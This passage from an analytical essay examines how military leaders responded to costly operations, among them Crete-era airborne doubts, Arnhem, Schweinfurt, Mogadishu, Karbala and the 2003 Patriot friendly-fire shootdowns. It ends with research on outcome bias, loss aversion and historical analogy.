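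The Swing Board took two weeks. Its most important finding was that airborne units and transport squadrons had to plan and train together much more closely. The War Department turned the board's work into a training circular, dated 9 October, which gave the planning of airborne operations to whichever headquarters commanded all the land and air forces involved. Paratroops were to land together in a small area, and ground or naval forces were normally to reach them within about three days. The department rejected some of the board's other proposals, including one to reserve transport squadrons almost entirely for airborne work, which it considered a waste of aircraft.

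The War Office and the Air Ministry ran a joint British inquiry and came to similar conclusions. They wanted enough time for rehearsals and crews who could drop men as accurately as bombers dropped bombs. Ritchie considers these the clearest airborne lessons the Allies wrote during the war. He is surprised that neither country's reports dealt with intelligence about the enemy, since poor intelligence had already caused trouble in North Africa.

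Marshall and McNair still doubted that the airborne division would work, so McNair ordered Swing to prove it with a large exercise. Its planners wanted to find out whether a division could fly for three or four hours on instruments across a large body of water, arrive at precisely chosen drop zones, land without excessive casualties, and then keep fighting. They also wanted to know whether aircraft alone could keep it supplied.

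On the night of 6 December 1943, 200 transports, many of them towing gliders, took off from airfields in North and South Carolina. They flew out over the Atlantic, then turned back in the dark to capture Knollwood airfield from a smaller defending force. Some of the gliders ended up in pine trees or power lines, and the one carrying the division's chief of staff landed on an artillery range. But most of the troops landed in the right place, and the division soon held the airfield. In 39 hours the aircraft delivered 10,282 men and 1,830 tons of supplies and equipment, and they kept flying when the rain turned to sleet. Two men died. The official count adds 48 minor injuries, which seems to understate the harm slightly, because Piasecki also mentions that a runaway trailer broke an officer's legs.

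McNair, who had been the chief umpire, wrote to Swing on 16 December that the division's performance "has convinced me that we were wrong". He recommended that the army continue to create and use airborne divisions, and Marshall agreed.

The exercise could have failed. The man judging it had expected the division to fail, and he had a specific recommendation ready if it did. Night navigation over water had gone wrong in Sicily only five months earlier, and the exercise repeated that task with far more men. Swing's stake in the outcome mattered less here than it had on the board, because his arguments could not affect whether 200 aircraft reached the right place.

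The Knollwood exercise was still an easier task than Sicily. The route was about 200 miles long, while the first American regiment in Sicily had flown 415, and nobody fired at the aircraft. The organisers postponed the exercise by a day because of bad weather, which a commander with an invasion fleet at sea might not be able to do. None of the four questions included a number for "excessive" casualties or a "precisely" chosen drop zone, so McNair had some freedom in judging the answers. Knollwood was good evidence that trained crews could deliver and supply a division, but much weaker evidence that the division could survive against a determined enemy.

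### Normandy and Arnhem

Normandy was the first large test of what the Allies had learned from Sicily, and they applied some of the lessons well. Airborne and air force officers planned the landings together for more than six months, special crews flew ahead to mark the drop zones, and white stripes on the aircraft helped Allied gunners recognise them. A British glider force rehearsed for months to capture one bridge, later called Pegasus Bridge, and took it skilfully.

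Other lessons were harder to apply. The planners changed the 82nd Airborne Division's objectives about a week before the invasion, which made much of its rehearsal useless. The air fleet had to grow so quickly that many crews were undertrained. According to Ritchie, the wind was too high for parachute drops on the night, but Eisenhower based his decision to go ahead mainly on conditions at sea. The British drops were accurate enough for the troops to secure most of their main objectives, but in the American sector only a minority of paratroops landed on their drop zones.

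Even so, the American landings threw German command into confusion and helped protect one of the beaches. General Omar Bradley, who commanded the American ground forces, seems to have lost all confidence in airborne operations after seeing the results. Ritchie thinks this was too extreme, since the Americans had already identified most of the problems after Sicily but had failed to correct them. Nobody knows how the beach landings would have gone without the airborne divisions, so it is difficult to say how much they contributed to the invasion's success.

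Three months later the Allies launched Operation Market Garden, a more ambitious attempt to capture a series of bridges in the Netherlands, the farthest at Arnhem, so that the British army could cross the Rhine. The drops were the most accurate of the war, with about 90% of two divisions landing where they should have on the first day. The operation still failed because the ground forces could not reach Arnhem in time, and the Germans killed or captured most of the British division there.

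Ritchie argues that the Allies failed at Arnhem mainly because they neglected lessons they had already written down. Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery obtained Eisenhower's approval for the plan before showing it to the airborne headquarters, and he consulted no senior air force officer about the airlift. Browning promised that his men could hold Arnhem alone for four days, although the American circular allowed about three and an American divisional commander had warned after Normandy that even two or three was too long. The staff did not properly follow up several reports of German tanks near Arnhem. The Allies also lacked the aircraft to deliver everyone at once, so later flights met fully alert defenders, much as the second German wave had on Crete. Ritchie thinks the Allies could have landed two full combat brigades at Arnhem on the first day if they had left some headquarters staff and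 supplies behind.

He argues that success had made these lessons easy to neglect. The German airborne attack on The Hague failed in 1940, but the wider campaign went so well that the Germans paid too little attention to that failure before they attacked Crete. Victories in Sicily and Normandy likewise led the Allies to neglect the lessons before Arnhem. The Allies applied the lessons of that defeat meticulously when they crossed the Rhine in March 1945. They chose objectives just across the river, waited until ground troops had begun to cross, and delivered both divisions in a single daytime lift.

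Success may not be the main cause, even though the pattern fits. The Allies had not forgotten Sicily, since they produced many reports about it. Haste distinguishes Arnhem most clearly. The planners had only a few days, compared with more than six months for Normandy and several months for the Rhine crossing. Ritchie gives short-term pressure as another reason why the Allies ignored what they knew. Victory may have contributed to the haste, though, because the rapid advance after Normandy made commanders want airborne operations at almost no notice.

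The decision to keep airborne divisions was therefore reasonable, but it did not justify every use of them. Normandy and the Rhine crossing support using them close to ground forces after long preparation. Arnhem counts strongly against sending them deep behind enemy lines at short notice, an approach the Knollwood exercise had never tested.

### How the German and Allied decisions differed

After heavy losses or scattered drops, Eisenhower, McNair and Bradley all doubted airborne forces much as Hitler did, though Eisenhower and McNair wanted to limit the size of airborne units rather than declare them finished. The main difference was that Hitler could act on his opinion without waiting for an investigation, while Eisenhower had to send his to Marshall, who wanted more evidence. McNair then had to watch the test in person and put his change of mind in writing.

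The American Swing Board compared several operations, including Axis ones. It could also consider a successful American drop at Nadzab in New Guinea that September, although the paratroops there met almost no resistance. Hitler had fewer operations to compare, but he could have learned something even from the contrasting landings around Maleme.

Resources also made a large difference. At the end of 1940 the American air force had only 122 transports, most of them obsolete. By the middle of 1942, according to the Air Force Historical Research Agency's *Airborne Missions in the Mediterranean* (1955), it had at least 11,802 on order. It could easily spare 200 of them for the Knollwood exercise in North Carolina. With much of its transport fleet wrecked and the Soviet Union to invade, Germany could not have staged a similar exercise in the summer of 1941, even if Hitler had been open to the idea.

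Germany probably could have run a smaller trial in 1942, while it was preparing to land on Malta. But no one seems to have settled what result would change Hitler's mind, and no exercise could have removed his distrust of the Italian navy. McNair let the result of the Knollwood exercise change his mind. If the transports had missed Knollwood, he would probably have recommended breaking up the American airborne divisions six months before Normandy.

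## What did other armed forces do after costly operations they could survive?

After five other costly operations, British and American leaders mostly kept the capability and changed how they used it. The Royal Air Force (RAF) moved most of its bombers from day to night. American bombers stopped flying deep into Germany until long-range fighters could escort them. The US Army stopped sending large formations of attack helicopters far behind enemy lines, and kept its Patriot missiles but gave their crews more control over firing. The battle of Mogadishu was the only case after which a government ended an operation altogether, and how much that battle affected American policy towards Rwanda is still disputed. None of these leaders had a trial like the Knollwood exercise to settle the argument, so most of the later evidence came from further fighting.

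### Heligoland Bight, December 1939

Before the war, the RAF expected bombers in close formation to protect each other with their gun turrets, without fighter escorts. Its first raids on German warships, in September 1939, achieved little. The official RAF history describes ineffective bombs, crews who could not find their targets, and an "over-optimistic view of what might be achieved".

The RAF sent three more raids against the German fleet in December. History of War's *Battle of Heligoland Bight, 18 December 1939* recounts that on 3 December 24 Wellington bombers sank a minelayer and all returned. On 14 December six of 12 were lost, but anti-aircraft guns accounted for half of those, so the belief in daylight bombing survived. On 18 December 22 Wellingtons reached the German coast. They found the warships in harbour and dropped no bombs, because they had orders not to endanger civilians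 on shore. According to the Bomber Command Museum Archives' *Significant Operations*, an experimental German radar had detected them 70 miles out, and a ground controller directed fighters to meet them. The Germans shot down 12 of the 22, killing 57 airmen, and lost two or three fighters.

The raid had almost no effect on the wider war, and the RAF could replace the 12 aircraft it lost. Commanders disagreed about what had gone wrong. Some blamed the crews for not keeping formation, and within days of the battle a group headquarters was still telling its squadrons that a tight formation could survive a long fighter attack with few losses. Others blamed the aircraft. The Wellington's fuel tanks did not seal themselves when hit, and German pilots attacked from directly to the side, where its turrets could not fire. The RAF could correct both faults, and if they had been the main cause, it could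 then have gone back to daylight raids.

The RAF instead gave up daylight raids by stages. The museum writes that it "effectively discontinued" daylight raids on mainland Germany after the battle. But it still sent Wellingtons to Norway by day until April 1940, when fighters shot down several more, and its light bombers kept flying by day for years. The change was easier to make because one group of bombers had already been dropping leaflets over Germany at night since the first week of the war and had lost few aircraft.

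Later evidence supported the view that unescorted bombers could not survive by day. In April 1942, the RAF lost seven of the 12 new Lancaster bombers it sent to attack a factory in Augsburg in daylight. But by bombing at night, the RAF had exchanged heavy losses for inaccuracy, which was harder to see and which it was slow to measure. In August 1941 a civil servant, David Butt, compared crews' reports with the photographs their aircraft had taken. He found that only about a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. The RAF responded partly by bombing whole cities, which even inaccurate crews could hit.

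The RAF resumed large daylight raids on Germany in August 1944, when more than 200 bombers, escorted by Spitfires, attacked an oil plant at Homberg and all returned. By then the Allies largely controlled the air over western Europe, so the raid is weak evidence of what escorts could have achieved in 1940. But it does show that the lesson of Heligoland Bight applied only to daylight raids by unprotected bombers.

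### Schweinfurt, October 1943

The Americans knew about the British losses when they began bombing Germany by day, but they thought the B-17 Flying Fortress would fare better because it carried more guns than the Wellington and flew higher. On 14 October 1943 the US Eighth Air Force sent 291 B-17s from England to bomb the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt. Their escorts ran low on fuel and turned back soon after reaching Germany. The Germans then shot down 60 bombers, and about 600 airmen did not return.

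That is a loss rate of about 21%. A crew had to complete 25 missions before going home. If every mission had been like Schweinfurt, its chance of doing so would have been about 0.3% (0.79²⁵), compared with about 36% at a loss rate of 4%. The Eighth Air Force could replace the aircraft it lost in one such raid, but it could not have kept up with the losses if it had flown such raids regularly.

The raid achieved its immediate objective of heavily damaging the factories. Its wider effect was much smaller because the Germans used up stocks, bought bearings from neutral countries and moved production elsewhere. After the war, American investigators found no evidence that the attacks on the ball-bearing industry had measurably reduced essential war production.

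For the rest of 1943 the Eighth Air Force did not fly deep into Germany in clear weather without escorts, and instead bombed nearer targets, often through cloud. Its commander, General Ira Eaker, did not conclude that daylight bombing had failed. He told his superiors that the German fighter force was close to breaking, and asked for more bombers, more fighters and extra fuel tanks to extend the fighters' range. He was too optimistic about the Germans, but he had identified what his force lacked, and the American aircraft industry could supply it.

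The losses do not fully explain the pause, because cloud would have prevented many deep raids that autumn anyway. Four months before Schweinfurt, General Henry Arnold, the head of the American army air forces, had already demanded a fighter that could accompany the bombers all the way. The raid made the need more urgent and silenced most of those who still thought bombers could do without fighters.

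The first group of long-range Mustang fighters began escorting bombers in December. The Eighth Air Force resumed deep raids before it had enough Mustangs, and on 11 January 1944, when bad weather disrupted the escort, it again lost 60 bombers. On 24 February it returned to Schweinfurt with escorts and lost 11 of more than 230 bombers. On 6 March it lost 69 over Berlin, more than in October, but it had sent about 700, so the loss rate was half that of October.

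It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the Mustang, because other things had changed too. General James Doolittle, who took command in January, allowed the fighters to leave the bombers and hunt German aircraft, and Germany was running out of experienced pilots. The comparison still favours the American decision to pause, since the raids became sustainable after the missing fighters arrived.

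The pause also gave Germany four months to disperse its ball-bearing industry. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, claimed after the war that repeated attacks would soon have brought arms production to a halt. He was guessing, and the American investigators' findings cast doubt on his claim. But if he was even partly right, the Allies missed an opportunity by pausing, even though the pause saved their crews.

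### Mogadishu, October 1993

The United States sent troops to Somalia in December 1992 to protect food deliveries during a famine. A United Nations (UN) force later took over the mission, and in June 1993 militiamen killed 24 of its Pakistani soldiers. The UN blamed the faction leader Mohamed Farah Aidid, and American special operations troops arrived in August to hunt for him. On 3 October they raided a building in Mogadishu and captured two of his senior aides and about 20 other people. Militiamen then shot down two American helicopters, and the troops fought through the night to reach the crews and get out. Eighteen Americans died in the battle, and most estimates put the number of Somalis killed at several hundred or more.

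The raid succeeded in capturing its targets, but with heavy losses. Television pictures of a crowd dragging an American's body through the streets mattered more in Washington than the prisoners did. On 7 October President Bill Clinton announced that he would send reinforcements and then withdraw all American forces by the end of March 1994. The hunt for Aidid stopped, and two months later an American aircraft flew him to peace talks.

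There was a tactical explanation for the losses, as there had been for Crete. The raid was the seventh of its kind, so the militia had already had several chances to study the method. In September the defence secretary, Les Aspin, had declined a request for tanks and armoured vehicles, which might have reached the trapped men sooner. Clinton seems to have decided that the objective was not worth more American lives, rather than treating these as faults to correct. That judgement was about the mission and did not depend on who had planned the raid badly.

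Support for the mission was also already weak before the battle. In September Congress had asked Clinton to seek its approval for staying in Somalia, and his officials had begun to look for a political settlement. Clinton might well have withdrawn the troops during 1994 without the battle, though probably later and with less publicity.

The United States gave up only a narrow capability, the use of special operations troops to fight a faction on behalf of a UN mission in Somalia. It kept using them for raids, which became far more common after 2001. Many people nevertheless believe that the lesson spread much further and led to deaths in Rwanda.

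The genocide in Rwanda began on 7 April 1994, two weeks after the last American combat troops left Somalia. Extremists from the Hutu majority killed between 500,000 and 800,000 people, most of them Tutsi, in about 100 days. A UN force of about 2,500 was already in the country. On 21 April the Security Council voted, with American support, to cut it to 270. In May the council approved 5,500 troops, but the United States was slow to help them get there.

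Clinton signed a new directive on peacekeeping on 3 May 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda. Before supporting a mission, American officials were to consider whether it served the national interest, had clear objectives and a realistic end, and had the backing of Congress. The mission in Somalia had seemed to lack these things, and the battle of Mogadishu probably made the conditions stricter. But officials had begun the review that led to the directive early in 1993, months before the battle, so the battle did not create the wish for such conditions.

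Other governments' behaviour also makes it harder to attribute American inaction to Mogadishu. Belgium withdrew its troops after Rwandan soldiers murdered ten of them, and then urged the UN to withdraw the rest of its force. No country capable of quickly sending a large force offered one in April. Rwanda had little strategic importance to the United States, which might have stood aside even if it had never sent troops to Somalia. The battle very likely contributed, given how recent it was, but nobody can say how much.

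The American departure from Somalia may also have had an important effect on the killers in Rwanda. In January 1994 an informant told the UN commander there that extremists planned to provoke the Belgian troops and kill some of them so that Belgium would withdraw. The American departure plausibly encouraged them to expect this, though the informant did not mention it in the warning. When a government retreats after a survivable loss, its enemies can learn how large a loss will make it retreat.

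The American reluctance to intervene later eased. A week after the battle, a ship carrying American troops turned away from Haiti because an armed crowd was waiting at the dock. But in September 1994 the United States sent about 20,000 troops there, and in December 1995 it sent a similar number to Bosnia. Both deployments followed political agreements that had reduced the danger. This suggests Mogadishu made American leaders more careful about casualties but still willing to send troops.

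### Karbala, March 2003

During the Cold War the US Army planned to send large formations of Apache attack helicopters far behind the front to destroy Soviet armour before it reached the battle. The Army had little chance to try this in combat. In 1999 it moved 24 Apaches to Albania for the war over Kosovo, lost two in training accidents and never sent any into action.

On the night of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, about 30 American Apache helicopters flew to attack a Republican Guard division near Karbala, south-west of Baghdad. As they passed over built-up areas, the lights below went out briefly, apparently as a signal, and Iraqis opened fire with rifles, machine guns and anti-aircraft guns. The Iraqis brought down one Apache and captured its two crew members, whom American troops freed three weeks later. The helicopters destroyed few vehicles, and nearly all the others came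 back damaged. Repairing them all took weeks. The losses hardly delayed the invasion, because jets and ground troops could destroy the same division.

Critics of deep attack thought the raid had exposed a basic weakness, that no armour could protect a helicopter hovering over hundreds of men with guns. Defenders of deep attack could point to a hurried plan. Fuel had arrived late, so one squadron could not go and the others left hours behind schedule, which meant their attack no longer coincided with the air strikes meant to support it. The planners also knew too little about where the Iraqi vehicles were and had chosen a route over towns.

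On 28 March, soon after the first raid, Apaches from another Army division attacked part of the same Iraqi formation. This time artillery and jets worked closely with them, and the pilots kept moving instead of hovering. Enemy fire brought down none of the helicopters, though the pilots found fewer targets than they had hoped for. One better-planned attack is not conclusive, but it suggests that poor planning caused much of the damage in the first raid. It is weaker evidence that helicopters were the best way to destroy the division, because jets could do so with less risk.

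The Army mostly stopped ordering massed deep attacks, though it did not ban them, and used its Apaches to scout ahead of ground troops and support them at close range. Then Baghdad fell and the war became a fight against insurgents, who had no tank divisions to attack. The raid and the change of enemy both gave the Army reason to order fewer deep attacks, so their effects are hard to separate. Army manuals kept a form of attack beyond the front under a different name, but the large night raid was no longer a central use of the Apache.

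The early fighting in Ukraine in 2022 seems to support the Army's caution. Russian helicopters that flew over defended territory suffered heavily from shoulder-fired missiles, and their crews began to fire from farther away. But these missiles were far more dangerous to aircraft than most of the weapons around Karbala, so this does not prove that the Army drew the right lesson from the 2003 raid.

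### The Patriot shootdowns, March and April 2003

In the same campaign, Patriot missiles killed three Allied airmen. The Patriot is an American air and missile defence system, and its main task in 2003 was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, judged it a substantial success in that task. Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended and destroyed at least eight. None of the nine caused damage or deaths.

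But Patriots also shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait on the night of 22 March, killing both crew, and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the F/A-18 was near Karbala, returning to its aircraft carrier. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it, but nobody was hurt.

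The share of Patriot engagements classed as friendly fire depends on whether the F-16 incident is included. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, two of them (18%) against friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, counts 12 engagements, three of them (25%) friendly-fire incidents. Hawley's figure is the better measure of mistaken firings because no Patriot fired at the F-16.

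The number of friendly aircraft in the sky explains much of why Patriots shot some down. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. The Defense Science Board pointed out that, with some 60 Patriot units in the area, the radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they did so two million times, even a system that made a fatal error only once in a million observations would be expected to shoot down two friendly aircraft.

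#### What the system did and what the crews saw

A Patriot battery had two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode it fired only when an operator gave permission, and in automatic mode it fired unless an operator stopped it. Hawley, an army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, learned from one of its engineers that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for defending the United States against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to intercept missiles at the edge of space, where there was less to confuse with a missile, but Patriot had to work at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft.

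The Army at first told Patriot crews not to use the automatic mode. It allowed the mode in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for crews to control each step of an engagement. Hawley heard of several occasions in that war when Patriots nearly fired on friendly aircraft. The Army was pleased with the system after the war, and then reduced its crews' experience and training. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of the dangers. A member of the team that investigated the 2003 shootdowns later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

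The Tornado was descending towards its base when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen showing a missile coming straight at them. They sent the electronic signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself and received no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

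The battery's crew had no good way to check what their screen showed. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal that all Allied aircraft used. The Tornado's own identification equipment had failed, probably through a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. The British board of inquiry thought that if the battery's crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

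*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the mistake to failed equipment on the Tornado, but the British board counted that as only one of eight contributory factors. Others included very broad criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile, which covered weapons from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have, and training that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. The British account is more convincing because the Defense Science Board found that the same type of identification signal had often performed poorly in exercises, so crews should have expected some friendly aircraft not to answer.

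After the Tornado's loss, Patriot commanders quickly put their launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before anything fired, but they left the batteries in automatic mode. On 2 April, interference between radars caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare to fire. But because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired by itself. Hawley says the interceptor searched for a missile with its own radar, found none and hit the F/A-18 instead.

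The commanders' improvised safeguard had therefore, in effect, turned a preparatory order into an order to fire. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the officer because he could have stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley considered this hindsight bias and doubted that the crew ever knew for certain that they were shooting at an aircraft.

#### Too much automation, or too little training?

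The Defense Science Board named three shortfalls: problems with the identification signals, poor information sharing between air defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace with many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control to address the third.

Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory reached a similar conclusion. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he divides the blame between designers and users. The designers had automated everything they could and left people to supervise whatever remained. The crews had then relied on the system more than they should have. He argues that an automatic system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. His team avoided putting too much blame on the crews, who had done what the Army taught them.

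*Machine Failing* looks for the cause much earlier, in how the Army bought its software. Raytheon, the main contractor, developed the system in a fixed sequence of stages, and operators could test it only near the end, when changes were difficult and expensive. According to the study, even experienced crews probably could not have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information to overrule the computer. This is a serious objection to just asking for more human control. Hawley partly agrees. He thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to watch a complex automatic system for hours and then intervene reliably within a minute.

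The two positions are easier to reconcile when the threats are considered separately. Waiting a little longer may help a crew a lot if it suspects its target is an aircraft, but a crew facing many ballistic missiles at once may lose everything by waiting. Hawley accepts that a high level of automation is necessary against such a missile attack. The mistake in 2003 was to use the settings for that kind of attack when the target might have been an aircraft.

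#### What changed afterwards

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, responded most quickly. After the second shootdown, it barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took the Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile might land before permission arrived. No later missiles needed intercepting, so the rule was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

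The Army changed both the automation and the training, but it changed the automation more. It added a control called Weapon Safe, which prevents the system from firing until an operator explicitly consents. This gave commanders the second look they had wanted in 2003 without the danger that putting launchers on standby had created. The Army also added checks to the firing decision and accepted that the system could be wrong.

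Instructors began to include incidents like those of 2003 in training and to teach crews how to question the computer's classifications. But the Army did not make the training much longer, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became expert. Hawley's team demonstrated a course based on repeated practice with difficult cases, with good results. Units could then acquire more of the training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important.

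Hawley had designed some of the reforms he wanted the Army to adopt, so he is not a neutral judge of whether the Army did enough. But the Pentagon's director of operational testing, whom he quotes in the Armed Forces Journal, also found that the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In tests of later software, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script. More than a decade after the shootdowns, the Army had made it harder for a Patriot to fire by itself but had not ensured that the person who had to approve a launch would know when to refuse.

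### Where the cases fit, and what they leave out

The table uses the four responses defined earlier. Describing the capability more broadly or narrowly would move several cases to a different row.

| Case | Response | What stopped or changed | What happened later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heligoland Bight, 1939 | Change | Most British bombers moved from day to night | Large daylight raids on Germany resumed in 1944 with escorts |
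| Schweinfurt, 1943 | Suspend | Deep daylight raids without escorts stopped | They resumed within months as long-range fighters arrived |
| Mogadishu, 1993 | Abandon | The United States ended its hunt for Aidid and left Somalia | It sent troops to Haiti and Bosnia under stricter conditions |
| Karbala, 2003 | Change | Apaches moved from massed deep attack to scouting and close support | The large night raid fell out of use without a formal ban |
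| Patriot, 2003 | Change | The Air Force restricted firing and the Army added a consent control | Automation stayed, and training improved only a little |

The table does not show how often armed forces change their methods after a costly operation or carry on as before. These cases are well known because something visible happened afterwards. People remember a president withdrawing an army, but few outside air defence have heard of Weapon Safe. Historians and inquiries also leave far more evidence about dramatic decisions than about a squadron's unannounced change of tactics.

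Decisions to carry on are especially easy to miss, and three of the cases include one. The RAF sent 22 Wellingtons to the German coast four days after losing half of a smaller force there. The Eighth Air Force lost 60 bombers over Schweinfurt and Regensburg in August 1943 and returned to Schweinfurt in October. The Army kept using the Patriot's automatic mode after the close calls of 1991. If the next operation had gone well each time, hardly anyone would now study these decisions. To estimate fairly how often leaders carry on, change, suspend or abandon operations, we would need a list of all costly operations, including those that led to nothing memorable, rather than five famous cases.

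## Why do leaders draw broad lessons from single events?

Historians have only a few costly operations to compare, and leaders usually know of even fewer. Leaders still draw broad conclusions from those few, probably because they rely on a handful of memorable events, see results more clearly than causes, and measure losses against what they expected. Some also cite an event to defend a policy they already wanted, which is hard to distinguish from learning. The best evidence that experience guides leaders comes from the alliances small countries chose after the two world wars. Laboratory experiments suggest how this happens, but few involved anyone who had held power.

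### The events that stay with people

In the classic account, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that an event shapes a person's later views most if the person experienced it firsthand, if it came early in adult life or a career, and if it had important consequences for the person or the nation. It also matters more if the person knows few other cases that might suggest a different interpretation. A young officer who has read little history and whose first battle is a national disaster meets all four conditions. With no settled beliefs to weigh the battle against, he may interpret later battles through it.

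The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *How to Learn Lessons from History* (2001) gives a similar account but adds the influence of recent events. People rely on the formative experience of their adult lives and on the latest event that seems to resemble the current one, which together make "a very small historical sample".

Jervis's conditions only partly fit Hitler's reaction to Crete. Hitler had few other airborne assaults to compare it with, but he was 52 and far from the battle. The conditions about first-hand and early experience also cannot explain how a lesson outlives the people who were there. Inboden (2013), in *Statecraft, Decision-Making, and the Varieties of Historical Experience*, identifies experience, memory, tradition and study as four kinds of history that officials use. Germany's century-long fear of another Copenhagen must have depended on the last three.

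Jervis also thought that people learn what happened better than why it happened. It is easy to see that a policy ended in war, but finding out why takes an investigation, and investigators may disagree. People who remember only the result tend to apply it too widely. *Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) describes how this happened repeatedly in the twentieth century. British and French leaders thought that overreaction and rigid diplomacy had caused the First World War, and this belief contributed to their conciliatory policy towards Germany in the 1930s. At Munich in 1938 they let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and war followed anyway. Later leaders resolved never to appease an aggressor. President Harry Truman had the 1930s in mind when he sent troops to Korea in 1950, as did Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, when he attacked Egypt in 1956. By the 1980s many Americans had replaced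 "no more Munichs" with a fear of "another Vietnam". In each case leaders were right that an earlier policy had failed, but that did not make the opposite policy safe.

### Reading too much into one result

Even people trained in statistics expect too much of small samples. In *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers* (1971), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported the answers of 84 people at two professional meetings of psychologists. The respondents imagined that an experiment on 20 people had produced a statistically significant result, then estimated the chance that repeating it on 10 more people would produce a significant result from those 10 alone. The median answer was 85%, but the correct answer is about 48%. Only nine people gave an answer between 40% and 60%.

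The first result was 2.23 standard errors from zero. If the effect is exactly as large as it appeared, a group half the size should produce a result about 1.58 standard errors from zero (2.23 ÷ √2). The second test needed about 1.64, so it had slightly less than an even chance of being significant.

A leader who treats one battle as a fair picture of all similar battles makes much the same mistake, with a sample of one. The comparison is inexact, because military operations are not random samples and nobody can calculate the correct answer for them in this way.

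Outcome bias can then extend the lesson from the decision to the person who made it. In the heart operation experiment described earlier, Baron and Hershey asked people to judge a past decision. In another experiment, they asked whether people would trust the same decision-maker again, which is closer to what a leader must decide after a costly operation.

The participants were 111 students in a class that Baron taught. They imagined that another student was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mixture. In one version, the other student drew first from the unknown deck and then from the half-red deck, and either won or lost both times. Participants said how much they would pay, or would need to be paid, to let this student make the next two choices.

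After two wins, 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let the other student choose and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. But the student who lost had reasoned better, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck contains few red ones, which made it sensible to switch, whereas the student who drew a red card had a reason to stay. Many participants therefore lost confidence in the better decision-maker because of bad luck, though about half did not change their minds.

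In a separate experiment, people rated a physician's future competence lower after a bad outcome, even when they had said the outcome should not count. The average gap was only about three points on a scale where 100 meant the most competent physician in the country. A few people openly treated luck as a lasting trait. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

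Baron and Hershey also tested their idea that an outcome draws attention to the arguments on one side, by asking 41 people how important each argument was. People gave more weight to the arguments for operating when the operation had succeeded, but only when a physician had made the decision. When a patient had made it, the outcome still affected how people rated the decision but had no clear effect on how they weighed the arguments, so attention explains only part of outcome bias.

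### How a victory can feel like a defeat

People judge results against a reference point, and changing that point can change their choice. Kahneman and Tversky showed this in *Prospect Theory* (1979) by asking students in Israel about hypothetical sums of money. One group of 70 imagined receiving 1,000 pounds, then chose between a certain gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining 1,000 or nothing. Another group of 68 imagined receiving 2,000, then chose between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing.

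Both groups faced the same choice between ending with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with 1,000 or 2,000. But 84% of the first group chose the certain amount, while 69% of the second group gambled. The students apparently treated the money they had just been given as their starting point and ignored the total they would end up with.

*Loss aversion* is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. In laboratory estimates, losses often weigh about twice as much as equal gains, though the estimates vary with the method and the stakes.

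Together these two findings could explain why a success can shock the leaders who achieved it. Suppose a commander values an island at 100 points and his losses in each earlier victory at about 10, so he expects to end up 90 better off. His losses in taking the island come to 60. He is still 40 better off than if he had not attacked, but 50 worse off than he expected. If a shortfall counts twice as much as an equal gain, this one upsets him as much as an unexpected gain of 100 would please him. If he had expected losses of 80, the same result would have pleased him.

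Germany's light losses in its victories of 1940 may have affected Hitler's view of Crete in this way. However, economists disagree about whether people usually judge outcomes against what they have or what they expected, and the example works only if the commander judges against expectations.

Loss aversion also does not clearly predict that a leader will give up a capability. Most of the Israeli students gambled when they faced a loss, and a leader who feels behind may send more troops to recover what the first ones failed to win. Loss aversion favours stopping only if the leader accepts the deaths as final and sees the next operation as a new gamble, in which the possible losses outweigh the gains.

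### What an analogy does in a decision

A lesson influences a new decision when someone judges that the new situation resembles the old one. In Khong's account, if events A and B share a feature X, and A also had a consequence Y, people infer that B will have Y too. He writes this as AX:BX::AY:BY. The inference is reliable only if X helped cause Y, which the resemblance alone cannot establish.

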